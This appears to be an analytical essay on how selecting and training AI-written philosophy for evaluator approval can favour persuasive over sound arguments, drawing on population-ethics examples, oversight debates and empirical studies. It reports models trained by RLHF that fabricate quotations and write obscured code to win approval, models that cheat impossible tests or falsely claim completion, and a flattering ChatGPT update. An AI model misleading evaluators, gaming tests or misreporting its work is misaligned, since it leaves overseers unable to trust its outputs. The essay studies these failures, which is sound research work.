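# Limiting optimization for evaluator approval in AI-written philosophy

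## Approval, soundness and the difficulty of checking a philosophical argument

Language models now draft philosophical arguments, raise objections and defend positions in ethics and metaphysics. An evaluator, either a person or another model, scores the drafts to decide which to keep, and developers often train the writing model further on those scores. The scores are a proxy for good reasoning, which nobody can measure directly. Proxies like this tend to become less accurate once people select for them, a pattern named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In engineering, a later test usually exposes the failure, because the bridge sags or the program crashes. Philosophy has few such tests, so evaluators could keep rewarding arguments that merely persuade them without anyone finding out. Limiting optimization for approval means keeping the benefits of selection by evaluators while reducing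 this loss of accuracy.

### An argument about creating happy people

Suppose a user asks a model whether we have any reason to bring happy people into the world, leaving aside their effects on everyone else. The model answers with a short argument:

- Existence premise: a happy existence is better for a person than never existing.
- Reason premise: if something is better for someone, we have a reason to bring it about.
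- Conclusion: we have a reason to create happy people.

It looks valid, and both premises look like common sense. The trouble lies in the words "better for".

Most of the appeal of the reason premise comes from ordinary cases. A nurse has a reason to fetch a painkiller because it is better for the patient than no painkiller, and the patient loses out if the nurse does nothing. In this sense of "better for", the loss sense, one outcome is better for a person than another if she would be worse off in the other. The existence premise fails in the loss sense because if a couple have no child, there is no child who is worse off for it.

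In *Better to be than not to be?*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012) defend the existence premise by giving "better for" a different sense. They rely on the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which to call a thing good is to say that it is fitting to favour it. In this preference sense, existence is better for a person if someone who cared about her ought to prefer, for her sake, that she exist. The comparison holds in a world where she exists, so there is someone for it to be about. It does not imply that she would have been worse off had she never existed, the absurdity that critics feared. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz list Derek Parfit, John Broome and Krister Bykvist among those critics. Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler have defended the view that existence can be better for someone.

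So the existence premise is plausible in the preference sense, while the reason premise gets its plausibility from the loss sense. If the model switched from one sense to the other, it equivocated. But the reason premise may hold in the preference sense too. Nearly everyone thinks we have a reason not to create a child who would live in unrelieved agony, although leaving her uncreated makes nobody better off in the loss sense. A defender can argue that if the preference sense can ground a reason in that case, it can also ground a reason to create a happy child. Opponents reply that the two cases differ, and that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. *Week 3*, a set of Oxford lecture notes from 2015 on person-affecting theories, points out a difficulty with that reply. When the child would be happy and nobody would suffer for it, it is hard to deny that we have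 even a weak reason to create her without also denying that the resulting state of affairs is better.

Knowing whether the conclusion is true would not settle whether the argument is good either. The survey article *Population Ethics* describes a total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, and person-affecting views, which deny that we have a non-instrumental reason to add happy lives. Someone who holds the total view may well accept the model's conclusion and still think this a bad argument for it, since her own reasons do not depend on what is better for the person created. Person-affecting ideas also do not all support the same conclusion. Arrhenius, in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, states the restriction as the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If existence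 can be better for someone, the restriction no longer rules out that a world with extra happy people is better.

A teacher marking the model's argument would have no answer key.

### Approval as a stand-in for soundness

Imagine two drafts of the argument. The plain draft admits that "better for" may be doing two jobs, and offers the agony case to support the reason premise in the sense it needs. The smooth draft begins with the nurse, passes in the same paragraph to a delighted newborn, and never raises the question. An evaluator gives the plain draft 60 points out of 100 and the smooth draft 80. (The numbers are invented.)

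Those numbers are the drafts' *approval*, the score or verdict an evaluator gives. *Soundness* is how well an argument supports its conclusion, regardless of what any evaluator thinks. Logicians use the word more narrowly, for a valid argument with true premises, but here it comes in degrees. Whichever side is right in the dispute about happy people, the plain draft is at least as sound as the smooth one, because it gives a reason for a step that the smooth one takes without comment.

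*Persuasiveness* is the part of an argument's power to win approval that does not come from its soundness. It depends on the reader. A specialist in population ethics might mark down a smoothly written draft for a move that other readers liked. Persuasiveness is not always bad, since clear prose wins approval and also helps readers. It does harm when it leads evaluators to rate a weaker argument above a stronger one.

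Approval is a *proxy* for soundness, a measurable stand-in for it. Testing how good a proxy it is requires *gold labels*, answers trusted enough to check the proxy against. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem can serve as a gold label. For the happy-people argument, the obvious candidate is the judgment of a panel of experts, but the experts disagree. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes this problem in moral reasoning generally: good reasoning is hard to tell from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict, and researchers need a ground truth to show that a method of judging works, but contested questions do not supply one.

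Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that people approve of. Developers have the model write two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model usually assigns each answer x a number r(x), and the predicted probability that people prefer x to y is 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). If the numbers are equal, the odds are even; if r(x) is higher by 2, about 88 people in 100 should prefer x. The developers then train the original model to write answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for drifting far from how it wrote before. The reward model is therefore a proxy for the evaluators' approval, which is itself a proxy for soundness. More comparisons help the reward model predict the evaluators' choices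 more accurately, but they don't correct any preference the evaluators have for smooth writing over sound reasoning.

Selection does not require training, of course. A user who asks for ten drafts and keeps her favourite is selecting on approval too.

### Is checking easier than writing?

None of this would matter much if evaluators could reliably catch bad arguments. People often base their hope that evaluators can do this on a maxim from computer science, that verification is easier than generation. For example, checking a password takes less work than guessing it. If the same holds for arguments, evaluators can supervise a writer who is better than they are.

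The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the maxim in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He says the intuition behind it comes from people who think about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The maxim then means only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a computer program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

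In the comments below the post, one commenter replied that the example proves little about delegating work, because an evaluator may reject a doubtful case and ask for another. An evaluator who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the first barely exceeds that height, and can likewise send back an inscrutable program after asking for one that halts. Another commenter said the writer should supply a proof along with the program, and the checker may then refuse any proof that is too hard to follow.

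This reply works well for programs but much less well for philosophy. An evaluator who sent back every draft in which a key word might change its meaning would send back most of moral philosophy, including the good part. The policy also rewards hiding flaws, because a writer can avoid raising doubts either by removing a flaw or by concealing it. The evaluator would send back a draft whose writer admits a weak spot and approve one whose writer has hidden it.

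Part of this worry already appears in the thread, where one participant argues that checking becomes hard when the writer is, in effect, searching for cases that will fool the checker. On this view, reviewing a paper looks easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. The optimist concedes that finding every mistake is hard, but argues that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He adds that although it may be very hard to tell whether software has a security hole, it is usually easy to check a correct claim that it has one. One AI could therefore write the code and another look for holes, with the human judging only the reported holes.

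Suppose a second model tries to do the same for the happy-people argument and reports that "better for" changes its meaning between the premises. With software, anyone who doubts such a report can ask for a demonstration, and the attack either works or fails. The argument can't be tested that way, so the evaluator has to decide whether the alleged flaw is a flaw, which is another philosophical question about as hard as the original. Later in the thread, the optimist suggests measuring how far this difficulty extends by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm once somebody points them out, then ten hours, then a hundred. Parfit raised his worry about existence being "better for" someone in 1984, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz were still answering it in 2012.

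Another commenter argues that confirming one reported flaw takes less work than certifying that no flaws remain. The AI can report a problem, somebody can repair it, and the AI can check again, over and over, without the evaluator ever being entitled to say that the argument is fine.

Some defects in a philosophical argument are easy to confirm. If an argument rests on a universal principle, a single clear counterexample defeats the argument, and a reader who could never have thought of the counterexample may see at once that it works. Misquotations and plain logical errors are also easy to confirm. It is harder to tell whether an argument is defective when the suspected defect lies in a concept that people use in good faith in more than one way.

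### Why philosophy is a hard case

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, sorts research fields by how people evaluate work in them. Some fields have a clear number to improve. In what he calls normal science, evaluators rely on experiments and formal mathematical methods. In conceptual research, neither helps much, so evaluators can only think about the work and argue over it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. Research counts as conceptual in this sense because of how people check it, regardless of the talents needed to produce it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics.

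A proof checker can test whether an argument is valid once it has been written in formal logic, but it can't determine whether it was written the right way. The happy-people argument passes if it is written with one symbol for "better for" and fails if it is written with two, and the philosophers debating it disagree about which version is right.

Philosophy may be the hardest kind of conceptual research to check. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares it with forecasting and with safety cases, which are arguments that some AI system will not do serious harm. Researchers cannot score a long-range forecast when it is made, but they can score the same forecaster on shorter-range questions or on older questions whose answers are now known. A safety case for a dangerous system is hard to test without risking the harm, but researchers can examine similar arguments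 about lower-stakes deployments. Philosophy, and especially ethics, has no such workaround, because there is never any feedback on whether an answer was right. Opinion may change and sometimes settle, but that does not show that the settled opinion is correct.

Carlsmith also leaves open the possibility that some philosophical questions, especially ethical ones, have no objective answer. In that case, good philosophy would be whatever humans would endorse on reflection, and a sound argument would be one supported by those standards. This would still be very different from relying on what an evaluator approves at a particular moment.

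Carlsmith still sees a use for human evaluation. One tool he recommends is what he calls the "generation vs. evaluation gap", which means drawing on the best human judges of philosophy even for reasoning that no human could have produced. As evidence that such judges exist, he observes that people in analytic philosophy agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, a novel argument or a forceful objection, though they agree much less on the big questions. He thinks the judges only need to be good enough to get a capable model to produce work at the level of the best human philosophers, even if they can't identify the truth themselves, because large numbers of philosophers at that level can be relied on to make progress. Even so, he takes the remaining disagreement as grounds for pessimism.

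The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a bolder version of the case in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), arguing that it is easier to see that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy as well as Parfit. If that generalises, human philosophers can grade models slightly better than themselves, those models can grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder". The graders would mark competence in reasoning and try not to mark agreement with their own views. Bentham's Bulldog admits that, at some level, recognising good philosophy might stop being easier than doing it, and that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally competent but never converge. A podcast conversation about these ideas at Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, included doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires, and a worry that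 graders who select against moral reasoning that looks weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

The Parfit example concerns a human author, and when readers admire a careful and original argument by a person, they rely partly on what they know about people. Carlsmith illustrates this with a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and coherent, and Bob could hardly have invented a false story with that much detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Detail, fluency and apparent candour go along with good philosophy in human writers, who find them hard to fake and mostly do not try. Training on approval pushes a model to produce whatever evaluators reward, including these marks of quality. So the ease with which readers recognise the quality of Parfit's work may not carry over to a machine that writes like him.

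Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and how philosophy makes progress, raised several objections in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He argued that human feedback is slow and expensive and has no trustworthy grounding, and that human evaluations do not look safe under superhuman optimization. In his view, techniques for extending human oversight with AI help have been underwhelming so far and seem to face special difficulties in philosophy. An AI might also look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of what human philosophers do. He added that much of human philosophy must be wrong because philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition such as analytic philosophy.

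Carlsmith's and Dai's views on optimization are closer than they look. Carlsmith argues that the concepts guiding an AI's conduct need to withstand only the optimization that a given system will actually apply to them. If the same is true of evaluators, Dai's warning about superhuman pressure becomes a question of how hard the system is optimizing for their approval and how much of that pressure they can withstand. Carlsmith and Dai could both be right, but about different levels of pressure.

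The objection from disagreement is harder to answer. Suppose the profession agrees that two philosophers are excellent, but they reach opposite conclusions about creating happy people. If there is a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Both arguments may still be good, in the sense that each gives its conclusion some support. But the consensus Carlsmith points to is then little help in judging which argument supports its conclusion better, and we need that comparison to select between drafts. Agreement about quality seems most useful for rejecting bad work, and much less useful for choosing among the drafts that remain.

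### What follows if checking is easier, equal or harder

If checking a philosophical argument is easier than writing one, evaluators can supervise a writer somewhat better than they are. The more effort they put into checking, the more closely their approval then follows soundness, because later readings catch mistakes that earlier ones missed.

If checking a philosophical argument is about as hard as writing one, an evaluator's approval is roughly as reliable as her own attempt at the question. She can still reject drafts that are worse than what she could write, but her scores for better drafts reflect something other than soundness. Building each new grader on the judgement of the last therefore yields little improvement over the first. Training a reward model to copy her judgement makes grading cheaper and faster but no more accurate.

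If checking a philosophical argument is harder than writing one, a capable writer can produce defective arguments faster than anyone can find the defects. Many approved arguments will then have flaws that nobody has found, and rereading them will help little. Selecting for approval might still remove obvious nonsense, but beyond that it mostly favors the more persuasive arguments.

Philosophy probably contains all of these situations, sometimes within one argument. A counterexample to the reason premise would be easier to check than to invent. But checking whether "better for" keeps its meaning throughout the argument seems at least as hard as writing the argument, and much harder if the writer is a fluent model.

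### Goodhart pressure and how to judge a remedy

*Goodhart pressure* is the push towards outputs whose approval exceeds their soundness. It comes from the amount of selection and the gap between approval and soundness.

If approval and soundness could be measured on a common scale, the plain draft might have a soundness of 55 and an approval of 60, and the smooth draft a soundness of 40 and an approval of 80. A reader who chose between them by coin toss would get an average soundness of 47.5, while one who chose by approval would get 40. Choosing by approval gives a worse result here because evaluators overrate the smooth draft by 40 points and the plain draft by only 5. If they overrated every draft by the same 20 points, the ranking would be correct.

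The amount of selection matters because drafts that are flawed but score higher than sound ones may be rare. If only one draft in ten is like this, a reader who gets a single draft will seldom see one, but a reader who has ten written and keeps the highest scorer will end up with one about two times in three. Training can raise the rate further by changing the model so that it routinely writes such drafts. If there were no gap between approval and soundness, all this selection would simply find better arguments.

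Each proposed remedy therefore faces three questions.

*Does it reduce selection?* Reading one draft instead of fifty makes a smooth draft less likely to appear and be chosen. It does the same to an excellent draft, so this kind of remedy always has a drawback.

Evaluators could narrow the gap between approval and soundness by learning to stop at each use of "better for" and ask who would be worse off if the thing did not happen. The smooth draft's score might then fall from 80 to 50, and the plain draft would win with the same amount of selection as before.

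If the winning draft is released with a note on the strongest objection to it, but the evaluator has already scored the drafts, the note only makes errors easier to notice. It changes neither the scores nor the winner. A later reader who takes the trouble to check may catch the shift in meaning, but this helps only if that reader can do something about it. If the evaluator reads the note before scoring and lowers the score because of it, the note narrows the gap between approval and soundness.

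## Why selecting for approval can favour persuasive arguments over sound ones

Evaluators make mistakes, but mistakes alone do not make selection harmful. If a reader's errors were random, so that she overrated a plain draft one day and a smooth one the next, choosing by her scores would still tend to find better arguments, only less efficiently. To expect something worse, one has to accept four premises:

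- Systematic errors: evaluators overrate certain kinds of argument again and again, for reasons that have nothing to do with soundness.
- Variation: a model can put more or less of whatever causes those errors into its drafts.
- Selection: choosing or training on approval picks out the drafts that have more of it.
- No correction: nothing that happens later brings the mistake to light.

Even if all four hold, the winning arguments might still be sounder than the losing ones, because selection can improve both reasoning and polish. Selection favours persuasiveness over soundness only where persuasiveness is the easier way to raise the score, and that varies from task to task.

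### Errors that evaluators share

The order in which a reader meets two moral cases doesn't affect which verdicts are right. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied that order for professional philosophers and two comparison groups without philosophical training. Some of the scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

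In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This time to reflect did not reduce the effect of order, or the effect of wording an outcome as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue were no less affected than the others.

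An effect like this helps a persuasive writer, who decides which case comes first. The smooth draft about happy people opens with a nurse and a patient in pain, and a reader who has just agreed about the nurse may carry that verdict over to the newborn. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected verdicts on cases rather than assessments of arguments, and a philosopher whose verdicts change with the order of the cases might still be good at evaluating other people's arguments.

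For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked readers to pick his answer to each question from among four of the model's. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% that the researchers had predicted. On two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, but it had picked up enough of Dennett's manner to mislead people who knew his work well. Mistaking the author doesn't mean that the experts misjudged the arguments, though, since some of the imitations may have been decent philosophy.

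In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Without known correct answers, we can't tell whether they rated it higher because it was better or because they liked its manner, and the same is true of almost any approval score in ethics.

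Researchers can judge more reliably whether evaluators have been misled when a task has a known answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, summarise earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Language models that act as evaluators have similar weaknesses. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added persuasive phrases, such as flattery and appeals to authority, to solutions to mathematics problems and had models score them. The phrases raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average, and larger models were hardly less susceptible than smaller ones.

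The phrases changed scores even for mathematical solutions, which a grader can check line by line. A grader has less to check a philosophical argument against, which is a reason to expect larger errors in philosophy. The evidence for this is indirect, because the studies with gold labels cover other subjects and those of philosophers lack such labels.

### What a model gains by writing towards the error

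Any writer can easily change the order, length, confidence and flattery of a text, so the variation premise needs little defence. It is harder to know how much persuasiveness a model gains by changing them, and what it loses.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people each talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. They measured how far the conversations moved people's opinions and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Part of that training used a reward model to predict how persuasive each candidate reply would be and send the one that scored highest, which is very close to choosing a draft by its approval score. Where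 these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

The models persuaded people largely by packing their replies with information. If developers reward a model for sounding well informed, it can add false claims when it runs out of true ones.

Changing someone's political opinion differs from earning a high mark for an argument, and a philosophical argument may contain no checkable facts. In philosophy, the counterparts to the statistics are probably fine distinctions, names of positions, and objections raised to be answered. Readers take these as signs of care, with some justification, but a model can add them whether or not they contribute to the argument.

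### An experiment on training for approval

The stated aim of that training was persuasion. Developers who use RLHF usually want correct and helpful answers, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would make a model misleading without anyone intending it.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks where they could check correctness, so that they could see when an evaluator approved something wrong. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the other task, from a programming benchmark called APPS, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

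The writers were small models with about seven billion parameters, first trained to imitate human-approved work. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues then trained the writer using one of two reward models. One was specific to the task and had been trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The other was a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

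Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

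| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | up 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | up 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | up 14.3 points |

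Approval rose in every setting, but correctness hardly changed. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' final error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the figures for wrong outputs only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong option, so both versions of the model defended the same false answer. Evaluators accepted that answer far more often after training, so the difference must come from the arguments given for it.

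Wen and colleagues read the arguments and found three changes. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence looked relevant. The trained model also kept to one side, while the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Finally, the trained model's causal fallacies were harder to spot. One question asked what redirecting money towards open-access journals would do. The trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for billions added to national economies. Wen and colleagues class these quotations as fabricated. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

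Something similar happened with the programs. After training, the model wrote code with fewer named parts and more tangled logic, so the evaluators gave up trying to follow it and relied on their tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and the evaluators found its mistake by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests that the evaluators wrote, and they accepted it. Training had not used the evaluators' tests, so the model had learned something general about how people check programs.

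Careless evaluators do not explain the results. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, and at least 71% of evaluators in every setting made more errors after training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for correct outputs, correctness improved and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. So the flaw in the reward seems to matter more than further training itself.

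### Flaws in the experiment

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

During training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that in 86 to 88% of cases the shortened story did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The model was therefore trained to win approval from reward models that could not check its answers, on questions it usually could not answer from the text it had.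 In the reruns with the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The original paper's first author told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that the human judges in the earlier study that supplied the ratings had not read the whole story either. The three reply that those judges had other help and that the paper does not mention the restriction.

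They then repeated one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the writer and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time, both the reward and accuracy rose. Accuracy went from 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%, though the training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%.

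When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not learn the answers, but it does not by itself explain why the older model got worse. Their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible therefore goes further than their results. They did not rerun the task-specific setting, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although its reward model also lacked the story. They also did not repeat any of the tests on people.

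The human findings are still valid as measurements. Human evaluators, who did have the passage, accepted the same false answers more often when the trained model argued for them. A model can learn to write that way from a reward that contains no instruction to deceive. But the experiment no longer supports a claim about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect is. In the corrected setting, the model told the truth, which was the easier way to get a high score.

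For philosophy, though, the flawed version may be the better model. A judge who sees an argument but not the story it is about is in roughly the position of someone marking an argument about creating happy people. The comparison is imperfect, because a philosophical argument states its premises and a good reader can think them through, whereas the reward model could not have worked out what happened in a story it had never seen. The corrected run shows that selection on approval can work well when the judge can look up the answer. Evaluators of philosophy have to rely on thinking instead, which may not be a good enough substitute.

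*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on what models do when they cannot succeed honestly. On programming tasks designed to be impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The small models given truncated stories were in a similar position. A model working on an unsolved philosophical problem may be too, if the evaluator wants a firm conclusion and the available arguments support only a tentative one.

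### Flattery in ChatGPT

A cruder example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed whatever they proposed, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had scored well on the company's standard tests and in trials with some users. OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

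Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have doubts about the experiment, but they accept that optimising for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They add that annotators' feedback differs from users' in important ways. A reader who asks a model to defend her own moral view is more like a ChatGPT user than an annotator, because she may want to hear that she is right.

OpenAI could correct this mistake quickly because flattery is easy to notice once millions of people see it. Users are much less likely to notice and report an argument that shifts between two meanings of "better for".

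### How many persuasive arguments are sound?

Some critics of approval-based selection think that experiments like these understate the danger, and they support this with a counting argument. It comes from the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Jan Leike. Leike proposed building an AI just capable enough at alignment research to help people develop better methods, instead of trying to solve the alignment problem once and for all. One commenter objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

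Another participant put invented numbers on the objection. Take every possible document 10,000 bits long, of which there are 2^10000. Perhaps 2^1000 are coherent English. Of these, 2^200 look to a reviewer like promising proposals, and 2^100 of the promising ones are correct. The chance that a promising document picked at random is correct is then

2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100,

or about one in 10^30. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the reviewer is 100 bits short, and no further selection for looking promising will supply them.

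More careful review rules out many wrong documents but can still leave far more wrong ones than correct ones. The thread includes guesses at how many documents would look right to one excellent researcher: 2^300 in a quick check during training, 2^250 after a day's thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If 2^100 of these documents are correct, the chance that an approved document is correct is only 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, even after five years of thought.

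Another commenter objected that the counting argument applies equally to human authors. Most of the possible documents that would impress a reviewer are wrong, whoever writes them, yet impressive work by a competent person is quite often right. The argument also gives much the same result for a poor evaluator as for a very good one, until the evaluator is almost perfect. The commenter found this plainly wrong, because how well people can judge claims must affect whether they can safely delegate the work. The defender of the counting argument agreed that they differed on this point.

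The defender answered that a human author knows something about how she arrived at an idea, so she can trust the process as well as the idea itself. If she shows her thinking, others can trust it too, because people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. Another participant added that although human proposals contain honest mistakes, nobody has searched through them for ones that look right but are wrong.

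Both sides are easier to assess if the count and the evaluator's skill appear separately, as they do in Bayes' rule:

odds that an approved argument is sound = odds that a draft is sound × (share of sound drafts approved ÷ share of unsound drafts approved)

The counting argument concerns the odds that a draft is sound before anyone judges it. It gets its enormous numbers by assuming that every impressive document is equally likely to be produced, which is not true of any model. A model trained on human text produces documents like those people write when they are mostly trying to be right. The fraction in brackets represents the evaluator's skill, which can make a large difference.

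Training on approval can damage both terms. It moves the model away from the way people write, and it can make unsound drafts harder to reject. For a rough sense of scale, assume that half of a model's answers are right and that evaluators approve 80% of the right ones both before and after training. If they approve 41.0% of the wrong ones, as they did before training in the reading experiment, about 66% of the approved answers are right. If they approve 65.1% of the wrong ones, as they did after training, that share falls to about 55%. This is a serious loss, but the share is still far above one in 10^30.

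The length of the evaluation also matters. The same commenter who rejected the sum thought that when evaluation is short, fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work. When it is long and well-informed critics can point out holes, he expected good work to become easier fairly soon, though he said this depends on the kind of work. Another commenter noted that some people see alignment research as similar to philosophy, at the vague end of a scale with mathematics at the other, and that vague concepts make evaluation harder. In philosophy, then, evaluation may have to be long before good work becomes easier than fooling people.

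One suggestion in the thread is that a model that only imitates existing research isn't rewarded for fooling reviewers, so its work should have no more persuasive but unsound arguments than human research already has. This no longer holds if someone asks the model for ten drafts and keeps the most impressive one, because that selects for approval.

### Whether anything corrects the mistake

Evaluators have always approved some bad arguments, and most fields recover. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. Physicists widely accepted the idea on little evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well where hypotheses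 are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology.

They doubt that it will work for alignment research done by AI agents. The agents would help judge whether the next generation of AI is safe, and an over-optimistic judgement could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. They are concerned about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This could go wrong even if the agents are not hostile, and Carlsmith likewise treats evaluation as a problem even with AIs that are not working against people.

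The argument about optimisation pressure applies to philosophy almost unchanged. Training on human feedback pushes a model to produce work that looks correct to human judges. The model loses reward only for mistakes the judges notice, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch.

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Review does a lot of good, removing 74 of the 100 errors, but 18 of the 26 that remain are subtle, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 69%. Human authors go through a similar filter when they write for referees, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about using the filter as a training signal. A model trained on it will make fewer obvious errors, but the training does not reward it for making fewer subtle ones. If a subtle error makes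 an argument more convincing, as a well-placed equivocation can, the training rewards making more of them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude, from reasoning rather than measurement, that AI-written research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research does.

Asking more people to read the argument helps only if they miss different things. If each of three evaluators passes a bad argument 65.1% of the time, all three will pass it about 28% of the time if they err independently, but 65.1% of the time if they make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases, and that AI agents trained against the same reward model all inherit its biases. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found are an example of a shared bias.

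Automatic detection did not help the evaluators in the reading and programming experiments either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

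Philosophy can correct itself. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers soon accepted that the view as it stood was wrong. The no-correction premise is therefore too strong if it means that philosophers never discover their mistakes.

The claim is more plausible for flaws that readers still dispute after someone points them out. In the same thread, a commenter argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Cryptographers have at least learned from successful attacks, whereas a philosopher who alleges an equivocation has to win evaluators' approval for the allegation, just as the original argument had to win it.

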